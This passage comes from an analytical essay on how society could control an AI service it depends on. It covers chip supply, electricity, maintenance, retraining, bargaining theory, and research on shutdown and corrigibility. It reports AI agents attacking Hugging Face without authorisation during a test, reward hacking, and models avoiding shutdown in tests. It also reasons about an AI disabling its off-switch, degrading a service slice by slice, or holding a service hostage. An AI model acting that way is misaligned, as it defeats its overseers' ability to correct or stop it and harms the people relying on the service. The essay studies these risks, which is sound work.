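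After that, the operator mainly loses the ability to grow. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would be nearly eleven times as powerful after two years. An operator that could get no more chips would fall far behind its rivals in training new models and would have trouble serving more customers, though its existing customers might notice very little for a long time. Denying chips is therefore a poor way to end interference that has already begun, but a reasonable way to stop a service from becoming larger and more powerful.

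People can withhold chips because so few companies can make them. When Sastry and colleagues described the supply chain in 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's most advanced AI chips. It had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depended on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. Sastry and colleagues thought this concentration made it feasible to govern AI through chips, but added that the concentration could change.

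Two years later, TSMC still has about 90 per cent of advanced chip manufacturing, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes much simpler chips, reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market analysts TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4 per cent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

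There is some sign of competition at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released products using the newest generation of circuits in early 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third quarter. But memory has become scarcer. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

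Refusing to supply memory or packaging would also do the least damage to everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. The other logic dies went into products such as phones and personal computers, so a general refusal to make advanced logic would affect those products too, whereas a refusal to supply memory would affect almost entirely AI.

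A chip embargo meant for one AI system would still fall on AI in general, hurting many people who had nothing to do with that system. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, so refusing to sell them chips would achieve little unless the cloud companies, which have many other customers, were also cut off. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. To reach one developer alone, chipmakers would have to sell to the cloud companies on condition that they did not rent to that developer, and someone would have to check that they complied.

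### Electricity

People who say that an AI can simply be unplugged usually have electricity in mind. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) as of November 2026. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site that led the ranking in September, is second at about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are estimates of capacity, not actual use, and about a fifth of such estimates are off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top two isn't certain. They also exclude cooling, which together with other overheads can add 20 to 40 per cent at peak.

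The company that supplies electricity to a site that big will know about it. But a grid power cut does not stop a data centre immediately, because data centres have backup power. Batteries take over first, and only have to carry the load until the generators start. Jason Agee's *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* finds that the batteries last from about one minute at the largest cloud companies to thirty minutes at some older or regulated sites. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026), most operators use diesel standby generators and store fuel on site.

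How long the generators could run depends on the size of their fuel tanks and whether anyone refills them. Nathalie Limandibhratha, a power analyst at BloombergNEF, says in an article republished by e-mc2.gr that there is no consensus on how many hours of backup a data centre needs, and that some businesses in Texas are considering 50 to 100. A grid company that cut off such a site might have to wait four days for the generators to stop, and would also have to keep fuel lorries away. The backup that operators buy to protect customers from accidents therefore also protects the operators from the grid company. People inside the building would not have to wait, since they can cut the power to the chips directly.

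Some operators now plan to do without the grid. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 data centres worldwide had only about 2 gigawatts (GW) of on-site gas power running, with about 114 GW more planned. By the middle of the year, Global Energy Monitor had counted 189 GW planned in the United States alone, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026), but one of the report's authors said it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals are realistic. Cleanview (2026), a firm that tracks data centres, expects on-site power at American sites to reach only about 3 GW by the end of 2026. The world's AI hardware already needed more than 10 GW in January, so most of it must still depend on the grid.

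This matters most at the largest planned sites. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the biggest proposals are for campuses that would build and run their own off-grid power supply. SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and data-centre industries, describes one for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, with over five hundred gas engines to supply 1.4 GW of computing hardware. The engines have a combined capacity of more than 2.1 GW, so many could fail without stopping the computers.

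A campus like that doesn't depend on a grid company, but it needs gas. Much of the power that a grid company would have had over it therefore passes to whoever runs the pipeline and whoever can refuse permission to build one. Cleanview reports that New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant to fuel a 2.45 GW power plant for an OpenAI and Oracle project. The refusal hurt no users, because the data centre wasn't yet serving any. Preventive control of this sort does the least harm before people depend on the service. After that, using it is more likely to hurt them, as with the hospital's off-switch.

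Cutting electricity from outside is also indiscriminate. According to Sastry and colleagues, most data centres hosted other work besides AI in 2024, and an outsider can't tell which model is running in a building. Even a site built for AI may have several users. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's use of Colossus 2 from June 2026, and a partnership that lets Cursor, a coding company, use Colossus. A power cut aimed at an AI in an ordinary cloud data centre would also cut off access to any hospital records kept there and stop any bank payments run there.

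That would give the public another reason to object to the cut-off and the operator more protection against it, even if the operator hadn't planned this. An AI service that shares a building with a bank's computers gets some of the bank's protection, because hardly anybody would be willing to turn off both. A large service also usually runs at more than one site. OpenAI alone was using about 1.9 GW by the end of 2025, so it might still have half its capacity even if it lost one of today's largest data centres.

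### Maintenance

The large computer clusters used to train AI models often break down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest model at the time on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours. About 78 per cent of these interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, because software handled the other interruptions.

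The three interventions presumably concern the training run, not hardware repairs. Software can automatically detect a faulty server, take it out of the job and restart the work on a spare, so a run can recover in minutes, but a technician still has to replace the faulty part.

Newer data from Meta show a similar pattern on a larger system. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, so reliability has improved. Hardware again caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and the job still spent at least 95 per cent of its time on useful training.

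Automation handled most of the faults. Some faulty chips, however, keep running and give wrong answers, which the industry calls silent data corruption. In Meta's job, seven machines caused 37 interruptions through silent data corruption or other numerical errors, and people took between several hours and several days to trace each cause. In one case, 32 numbers out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. Without skilled staff, a service could perhaps keep running through such faults, but its answers might gradually become less trustworthy.

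The problem is worse for larger jobs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would hit a failure every 18 minutes. The usual method stops every GPU until the job is repaired, so the job would spend ten of those minutes recovering and only 44 per cent of its time training. Their method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault, which raises the share of time spent training to 80 per cent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that network faults alone can crash a single large training job at Alibaba once or twice a month.

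Hardware faults would disrupt training well before they ended a service that answers questions, because training needs thousands of chips to work in step. A service can divide its users among many separate groups of chips, and when one group fails the others keep running.

Restarting a failed job on the same hardware is sometimes enough to fix it. This worked for 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and for 73 per cent in a study of a 256-GPU system. *Leto* (2026), which collects these figures, distinguishes such failures from those in which somebody has to reset, repair or replace the hardware. The two results are too far apart to give a general rate, and some of the failures that a restart did not fix may have been software bugs. *Leto* also cites a finding that newer H100 chips have uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often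 as the previous generation, possibly because they have more memory.

IBM's failure rates give a better idea of what would happen if the technicians stayed at home. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through breakdowns, IBM reported that 2 to 5 per cent of the hardware in its AI systems failed each month, and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If nobody repaired anything and no failed machine came back, 78 per cent of the machines would still work after a year at the lower rate, and 54 per cent at the higher. The real decline could be slower, since a restart brings some machines back, or much faster, since a failure in the cooling or the network can take out a whole building. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's newer data, but people were looking after the cooling in that building.

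A strike by technicians would probably degrade an AI service over months, with some risk of a sudden stop. The strikers could not target a particular system, because the operator could move its most important one onto the machines that still worked and shut down less profitable ones. Users would get a slower and less reliable service, which is one of the harms that people fear from an AI that withholds its services.

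Maintenance also depends on the supply of chips. Faults in high-bandwidth memory caused 23 per cent of the interruptions in Meta's newer job, more than any other cause. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a permanent fault probably means replacing the whole package, and memory is the industry's scarcest component. Operators keep some spare GPUs ready, which Salpekar and colleagues use to save up to five minutes per restart. If operators were denied new chips, they would eventually use up those spares, and the number of working GPUs would begin to fall.

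Automation has already reduced the need for people to run these systems, though not to repair them. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips in which the longest failure-free run of any large job rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. Automatic recovery also reduced the operators' work. The people who replace the parts still have leverage over such a system, at least until machines can do that work too.

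### Retraining

An AI needs electricity to run, but it can keep working without retraining. Its information would gradually go out of date, so a hospital's system, for example, would eventually lack information about new drugs. Withholding retraining is therefore a weak form of pressure, and control over retraining matters mainly because it lets people change the AI.

Suppose the hospital's AI has started to delay blood deliveries. The engineers could threaten to switch it off if it happens again, which would give the AI a reason to stop but wouldn't change its inclination to delay them. Or they could retrain it to remove that inclination. Unlike a threat, retraining doesn't depend on the AI believing that the engineers will follow through, and if it works, nobody has to stay ready to switch the AI off. But the engineers have to know what the retraining changed. An AI that valued its present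 aims might also regard retraining as a penalty, in which case the prospect of being retrained could itself work as a threat.

If people could reliably set and reset what an AI was disposed to do, they would control its power over them, and that power would no longer be domination in the republican sense. This is an odd remedy for a republican because it seems only to make the master kinder, but here someone other than the master decides on the kindness. However, the operator's engineers would be the ones controlling the AI's dispositions, and everyone else would depend on them.

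The answer depends on how reliable retraining is, and the record is mixed. A good deal of a model's behaviour comes from post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of data and teaches the model how to respond. Developers use it successfully every day. But reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task its developers intended, has continued throughout 2025 and 2026 despite their efforts to stop it. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a long-standing problem that occurs in all current frontier language models. The report also notes that persistence, which makes a model useful on long tasks, can amplify behaviour its developers did not want.

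OpenAI also measured how often a model tried to break into computer infrastructure during a cybersecurity test, first in the bare test environment and then with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. The rate could be more than 100 times lower in the second setting. This is the company's own measurement, made after an embarrassing incident, on one kind of test. It suggests that changing a model's instructions can make its behaviour safer more quickly than retraining can. But a disposition that varies so much with the surroundings is hard to verify after retraining, because a model may behave well in every test its trainers think of and still behave differently in a hospital.

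Retraining can make unwanted behaviour rarer, but it can't yet guarantee that the behaviour is gone. It is the most selective of the inputs because it affects only one model. It also need not interrupt the service, since the old version can run until the new one is ready. But if the old version is the one delaying the blood, the delays could continue until then. Retraining may also remove abilities that users rely on.

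Retraining is also limited because it produces a new set of weights and leaves every copy of the old set unchanged. The operator has to find and replace all of those copies. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how difficult this can be, even for a company that is searching its own computers and has every incentive to be thorough. By July 23, 2026, its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On July 29, they found another saved version from the same family that was still in light use.

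Finding copies elsewhere would be much harder. Sastry and colleagues warn that thieves could steal an unreleased model's weights and run them on unmonitored hardware. If a developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and the developer's later retraining won't change it. The developer can still retrain the version that hospitals use, which may be the one that matters for an indispensable service, but it can no longer claim to control what the model does everywhere.

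### Noticing a problem

These powers are useless to people who don't know they have a reason to use them. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how long it can take to find out. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack without authorisation during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11 to 13, 2026, while Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026), dates the start of the attack to July 9. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20, a week after it ended.

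Throughout that time OpenAI could have stopped the agents. It ran the models and the test, and on July 20 it started to shut things down within hours. But it had not understood what was happening. Its monitoring had raised an alarm about activity in the same test as early as June 27, and the staff on duty advised that stopping was unnecessary. A second alarm on July 5 led them to take part of the system offline, but tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response.

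Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, which it announced on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data, an exchange that Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI learned that its own system was responsible only after a new alarm on July 19 led it to investigate. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had recovered and reported them to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced some of them after the attack. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the harm and OpenAI was able to shut off the system causing it, but neither knew that they were dealing with the same incident.

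The models were running in a research environment with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI found that the monitoring it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, so an ordinary service might do better at catching them. Customers would also notice at once if an indispensable service stopped. But a slow decline, such as the hospital's growing waiting list, could go unsuspected for far longer than a week, and the patients, like Hugging Face, might know that something was wrong before the people who could act on it.

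### Speed and cost

Turning off an AI service's chips or electricity stops it almost immediately, but also immediately harms everyone who relies on it. Denying it new chips does users little harm at first, but also does little to restrain the service. A careful society might therefore use slow controls like this one early, before it depends on the service, and keep the fast ones for an emergency in which losing the service would be the lesser harm. Retraining the AI could spare people this choice if it were reliable enough.

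| Input | Who controls it | How soon withdrawal takes effect | Can it stop one system alone? | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: running chips | Cloud companies and the operator | At once | Yes, where the holder knows which chips the system uses | The service, until it moves to other chips |
| Compute: new chips | TSMC, three memory makers, ASML and the chip designers | Deliveries end after two to four months; the effect on the service may take years | Hardly, because cloud companies share chips among many customers | Little at first, then a service that cannot grow |
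| Electricity | Grid companies, fuel suppliers and staff on site | At once from inside; up to several days from outside if the site has backup | Not from outside, though staff can cut power to particular machines | Everything in the building, including work unrelated to AI |
| Maintenance | Data-centre technicians and hardware vendors | Over months, with some risk of a sudden failure | No, because the operator can move a system to working machines | A slower and less reliable service |
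| Retraining | The operator and anyone else who has the weights | Withholding it: slowly, as the model becomes outdated. Imposing it: after training and testing | Yes, but it changes only the copies that the trainer controls | Possibly some abilities, while the service continues |

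## Would the threat of a cut-off restrain an AI?

The hospital's engineers can stop the AI's chips at once, and other people control inputs that take longer to run out. But the threat of a cut-off restrains the AI only if the engineers would actually do it and the AI would mind. It is doubtful that the engineers would do it, because a cut-off also hurts the patients, and doubtful that the AI would mind, because a machine can need electricity without caring whether it gets any.

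### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person. He held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence increases with how much B wants something that A can grant or refuse, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere, after accounting for the drawbacks of switching. This power is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A has it even when asking for nothing.

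Dependence is usually mutual, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B. A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A. Emerson denies that equal powers cancel out. He compares Leopold and Loeb, two Chicago students who committed a murder together, with a pair of casual friends. Both relationships may be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb could get each other to do things that no casual friend would do. Emerson's position is closer to Schmidt's view of equal power than to Pettit's 1996 argument, although Emerson was explaining influence rather than defending a theory of freedom.

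An unequal relationship tends to change, because the stronger side uses its advantage and the weaker side looks for relief. Emerson derives four ways to restore balance and illustrates them with children who want playmates. A and B have only each other until C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A. B now needs A more than A needs B, and A starts to get his way. B can restore the balance by losing interest in playing, finding other friends, making A value his company more (typically by giving A status), or joining forces with C so that A has to deal with them together.

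A society that depends on an AI has the same four options. It can reduce its need for the service or develop a substitute. It can provide something the AI or its operator values and can't get elsewhere. Finally, cloud companies, chipmakers and electricity suppliers can agree to act together, so that an operator refused by one can't turn to another. The first two options reduce the AI's power over society, while the last two increase society's power over the AI. Schmidt would prefer the first two, because the others leave patients just as exposed if the service stops.

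Emerson distinguishes all four from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values until obeying no longer hurts. Hospital staff might come to believe that the AI's decisions about beds were always sensible. They would resent those decisions less but be just as vulnerable to the next one.

To make the stronger party, A, want more, B has to court it and hope that works. If the stronger party is an AI, however, its designers may be able to directly influence what it wants, including how much it would mind a cut-off.

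### Dependence and the terms of a bargain

Emerson left open how wanting something and lacking alternatives combine to determine dependence. Bargaining theory offers one way to quantify the result. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties who can gain by cooperating will divide the proceeds to maximise the product of their gains. Each side's gain is what it receives above its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets while cooperation has broken down. If the parties can transfer value freely and neither is the better negotiator, each receives its disagreement payoff plus half of their combined gain from agreeing.

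Suppose cooperation between a society and an AI is worth 100 a year, and in a stoppage society would lose 60 and the AI 20. The numbers in this and the following examples are invented. The disagreement payoffs are −60 and −20, a total of −80, so agreeing makes the parties better off by 180, and each gains 90. Society's share is −60 + 90 = 30, and the AI's is −20 + 90 = 70. Dividing the 100 equally would give gains of 110 and 70, and their product of 7,700 is smaller than 90 × 90 = 8,100.

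| Cost of a stoppage to society | Cost to the AI | Joint gain from agreeing | Society's share | The AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 100 + 60 + 20 = 180 | −60 + 90 = 30 | −20 + 90 = 70 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 + 60 + 60 = 220 | −60 + 110 = 50 | −60 + 110 = 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 100 + 60 + 0 = 160 | −60 + 80 = 20 | 0 + 80 = 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 + 20 + 20 = 140 | −20 + 70 = 50 | −20 + 70 = 50 |

An operator's share could be fees and favourable regulation. If the AI has its own aims, its share might be computing time or freedom to pursue those aims. No cut-off happens in any of these cases, and nobody has to threaten one. Society gets only 30 in the first case because both sides know what would happen if they failed to agree. Republicans would recognise this as the influence of a power that its holder never uses.

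In this model, society's share is always 50 plus half the difference between the AI's loss from a stoppage and society's own. Society can therefore improve its terms equally by raising the AI's loss or by reducing its own by the same amount. Reducing its own loss, by having a fallback, also makes a breakdown less dangerous. Society gets 50 in both the second and fourth cases, but if the parties misjudge each other and the service stops, it loses 60 in one case and 20 in the other.

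Nash's solution assumes that each side knows what the other would lose, and that the service would stop if they failed to agree. If the AI believes that society would give in before allowing a stoppage, society can no longer use the AI's potential loss of 60 to secure a share of 50.

### Threats that hurt the threatener

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A person who makes a threat typically says he will do something he would rather not do when the time comes. If the threat fails, the other party has already done the harm, and carrying out the threat only hurts him further. The other party can work this out in advance and ignore the threat.

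Suppose the AI's delays to blood deliveries would do the hospital 10 units of harm over the coming year, while switching the AI off would do 60. The engineers would do better to put up with the delays, and the AI can predict that they will. They might switch it off anyway if they thought giving in would invite worse behaviour later. But they would have to explain to this year's patients why the hospital was letting them suffer to improve its position in future negotiations with the AI.

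The threat becomes more believable as the AI's behaviour gets worse. If the AI has stopped work, the hospital is already losing 60, and switching it off adds little to that loss unless the AI was about to start again. So the engineers' threat is weakest against small abuses. An AI could make the service slightly worse each month without any single decline being worth a shutdown. Schelling later discussed this slice-by-slice method under the name "salami tactics".

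A smaller penalty is more credible. If the engineers can take away some of the AI's computing power and harm the hospital by only 5, they have good reason to do so to end delays that harm it by 10. The AI must still lose more from the penalty than it gains from the delays. The reduction may also hurt the wrong party, since the operator decides which of its work to slow.

Schelling also suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, because carrying out the first few shows that the rest are serious. A government could stop an operator's deliveries of new chips, then have cloud companies withdraw a tenth of the chips it is already using, and go further only if nothing changed. This gives both sides a chance to stop before the damage is severe, but it also gives the operator, or the AI, time to find other hardware.

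He also thought that people who would never choose a disaster may still risk one. Suppose the engineers can restart the system during working hours, with a one-in-ten chance that it won't come back. The expected loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6, which is less than the 10 they lose from the delays, so they might do it. But the patients would bear that risk without having been asked.

An automatic cut-off takes the decision away from the engineers. For example, the electricity supply might end each month unless an inspector renewed it. If nobody can override the mechanism, and the AI knows this, it no longer matters that the engineers would lose their nerve. But they also can't intervene when the mechanism is wrong. A rule that stopped a system at every alarm would have stopped OpenAI's cybersecurity test two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but in a hospital it would halt the ambulances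 at every false alarm. Fixing in advance when a cut-off will happen is also a step towards constitutional provision.

Unions and governments that impose embargoes also struggle to make threats believable when carrying them out would hurt their own side. The most dependable way to make such a threat believable is to reduce the harm it would do to the side making it. If running the hospital without the AI meant a loss of 5, the engineers wouldn't need any of Schelling's devices.

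### Who can hold out longer?

The annual figures don't show when the losses occur. For a hospital, the first hours of a stoppage are probably the worst, because ambulances are already on the road and operations have begun. After several days, staff will be ordering blood by telephone and tracking beds on paper. The service will be slower and more expensive, but fewer people will be in immediate danger. A small reserve that gets the hospital through the first days may therefore improve its bargaining position more than an excellent substitute that takes a month to start.

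During a cut-off, a company that sells an AI service loses revenue every day while paying for idle chips, and customers who have found a substitute may not return. The company's losses may grow as the hospital's shrink, so if the hospital survives the first week, a longer cut-off may favor it.

A stopped AI loses only what it would have achieved in the meantime. Unlike a person, it does not get hungry or run out of savings, and its weights can remain in storage until somebody starts it again. A week's suspension could ruin a plan with a deadline but would barely affect an aim that can wait.

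In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two parties take turns making offers, and the more patient a party is, the larger its share. Suppose that with each week of delay, a deal keeps 80 per cent of its value to society and 95 per cent of its value to the AI. If society makes the first offer, its share is (1 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.95), or about 21 per cent. If society were as patient as the AI, it would get about 51 per cent.

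An AI willing to wait for results would care much more about a permanent shutdown than a temporary one, because it would lose everything it hoped to achieve later. People can credibly threaten a permanent shutdown only if they could manage without that AI for good. The most convincing threat would be to replace it with a different AI, which is possible only if another one can do the work and the hospital has prepared for the change.

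### An AI that minds shutdown

A threat can work on an AI that feels no fear. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it would reliably choose the first. By this definition, an AI prefers to avoid shutdown if it would reliably choose to keep running when nothing else was at stake. If an AI has no such preference, someone who controls its electricity can stop it but has no power over its conduct in Emerson's sense, because the AI doesn't want anything the electricity provides.

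An AI with goals has a simple reason to mind being cut off. As Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent with almost any goal has an incentive to prevent its shutdown, since it will usually achieve more of that goal by continuing to operate. By "corrigible" they mean an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off.

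The incentive that makes an AI respond to a threat also gives it a reason to remove the threat. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. The AI can avoid destruction by cooperating, but it can also seize the detonator or gain control of the person holding it. Armstrong thinks an extremely intelligent AI would find this only slightly harder than misbehaving without the detonator there.

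Raising the AI's loss from a cut-off strengthens society's bargaining position, but it also gives the AI more reason to disable the switch. In the bargaining example, raising that loss from 20 to 60 increased society's share from 30 to 50. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-four chance that people will shut it down even if it behaves well. It would then give up as much as 5 to disable the switch when it stands to lose 20, and as much as 15 when it stands to lose 60. A threat of shutdown should therefore come with a believable assurance that the AI won't be shut down if it behaves well, since an AI that expects to lose everything anyway has nothing to gain by cooperating.

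In an earlier paper, Thornley proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, an agent will try to keep its shutdown button unpressed if it prefers what it expects to happen that way, and will try to get someone to press the button if it has the opposite preference. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on law and the interruption of AI agents, points out a trade-off in these results.

According to *The Law of Stop*, the qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to tell options apart, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button. A hospital would want both qualities in a system that plans its supplies.

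In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that these arguments prove less than many people suppose. Respect for human wishes could be one of an AI's several goals. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button, but an agent that respected a request to stop would care about that too. An AI that cares about people should also take an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying on would be harmful. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, but he does not deny that they may resist in milder circumstances. Some leading models have avoided shutdown in some tests, though he reports that clearer instructions can greatly reduce or eliminate this.

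If Thorstad is right about a particular AI, people don't need to threaten it, because they can ask it to stop. A threat is useful against an AI that wouldn't stop when asked but would behave well to avoid being stopped. Such an AI also has a reason to disable the off switch.

### An AI that is indifferent to shutdown

Armstrong proposed to remove that reason by making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. If such an AI decided to turn against people, it probably wouldn't bother to seize the detonator first, since a plan without that step is simpler. People could then destroy it.

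Soares and colleagues show why this is hard to achieve with a fixed reward for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the agent will try to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward that exactly matches what the agent expects to achieve by continuing removes both incentives, and that amount changes whenever the agent's prospects do. They therefore examine a version of Armstrong's method in which the compensation adjusts automatically. When people press the button, the agent receives its ordinary reward for shutting down, minus what it expected to get from that reward, plus what it would have expected to achieve if nobody had pressed the button.

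People can shut down an indifferent agent without a struggle, but they can't deter it by threatening to. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 100 by behaving well and 110 by delaying blood deliveries, provided nobody switches it off. The engineers announce that they will switch it off if it delays them. An ordinary agent would compare 100 with whatever shutdown is worth to it, and might behave. For the indifferent agent, shutdown after a delay is also worth 110, because the compensation has risen with its expectations, so it delays the blood. Soares and colleagues prove in general that, until the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press it.

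An AI's indifference to being switched off is a serious disadvantage when it provides an indispensable service. An off-switch can't make a machine work, so it helps prevent the AI from withholding the service mainly as a threat, and the threat has no effect on an AI that doesn't mind being switched off. This is partly offset because such an AI has one less motive to withhold the service, since it has no reason to hold patients hostage to stay switched on.

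An AI with fully adjusting compensation also differs from the AI in the third bargaining case, which loses nothing in a stoppage but still prefers an agreement worth 80 to one worth less. With fully adjusting compensation, the AI has no preference between reaching an agreement and being shut down, so no bargain over shutdown is possible, however the 100 is divided.

Soares and colleagues found two further faults in the method. One is that the agent won't give up even a little to make sure that the systems it builds obey shutdown commands. A hospital AI that wrote a separate program to dispatch ambulances might leave out the off-switch to save a little effort. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this by counting an AI as shut down only when any subagents it has created have stopped too.

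Second, the agent has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent then expects 10 if the button stays unpressed, because that happens only after heads, and the compensation gives it 10 if the button is pressed. By the same reasoning, a hospital AI might arrange to be switched off whenever deliveries failed, which is when the hospital would need it most.

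### Indifference without compensation

Thornley takes a different approach, training agents to have preferences only between trajectories, or possible "lives", of the same length. For example, an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips would prefer the life with more paperclips if two lives ended at the same moment. If one life were longer, it would have no preference and would choose at random. Adding any number of paperclips to one of the lives would not change this, so the approach does not need an exact match. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as though it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. He argues that it would therefore allow shutdown even if its other aims were bad.

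The threat of shutdown would not restrain this agent either, since it only changes how long the agent is likely to run. But other penalties might, such as taking away half its chips. That would leave it with fewer paperclips in a life of any given length, and it does have preferences about that. Engineers could then use smaller cuts in its resources for deterrence, which they could threaten more credibly than a shutdown. The AI would have a reason to resist these cuts but no reason to disable its off-switch, so people would still have a last resort if the penalties failed. This follows from the theory's definitions, which a trained system might satisfy only roughly.

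Thorstad objects that this neutrality about length makes agents less useful. His example is a simple computer game in which an agent collects coins for two moves, or for five if it first presses a button that delays its shutdown. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, even when it could collect far more coins in the long one. The objection has some force for a hospital, which would want its logistics system to make some effort to prevent an accidental outage. Engineers who installed a neutral AI would have to guard against outages themselves.

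Designers could go further and build an AI that wants to be shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends this idea partly because an AI that worked out how to escape human control would then shut itself down. Threatening such an AI with shutdown would encourage the behaviour the threat was meant to prevent. Soares and colleagues worry that the AI would do harm to make people switch it off, while *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious. The safety mechanism is in any case unattractive for an indispensable service, which would stop without warning once the AI became capable enough to escape human control.

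### The switch as a source of information

An AI might also leave its off switch alone because it thinks the person who controls the switch knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

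Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, she will allow the plan only if it is good, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore asks her first and lets her switch it off if the plan is bad.

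The result depends on her judgement. If she is wrong 30 per cent of the time, asking is worth 4.2 − 1.2 = 3, which is still better than acting at once. If she is wrong half the time, asking is worth only 1, and the robot does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off-switch. The robot's uncertainty matters just as much. If it were sure that its plan was worth 10, any chance that the human would make a mistake would be a reason to disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the human first communicates her preferences. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

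This robot lets a human switch it off because it treats her decision as evidence about what is good for her, not because it fears shutdown or is indifferent to it. That works only while her decision is such evidence. If hospital managers switched the system off to win a concession from its operator, or to show that they were serious, the AI would learn less from the shutdown about what is good for them and have less reason to allow the next one. Using the switch as a bargaining tool could undermine the cooperation that made the AI safe.

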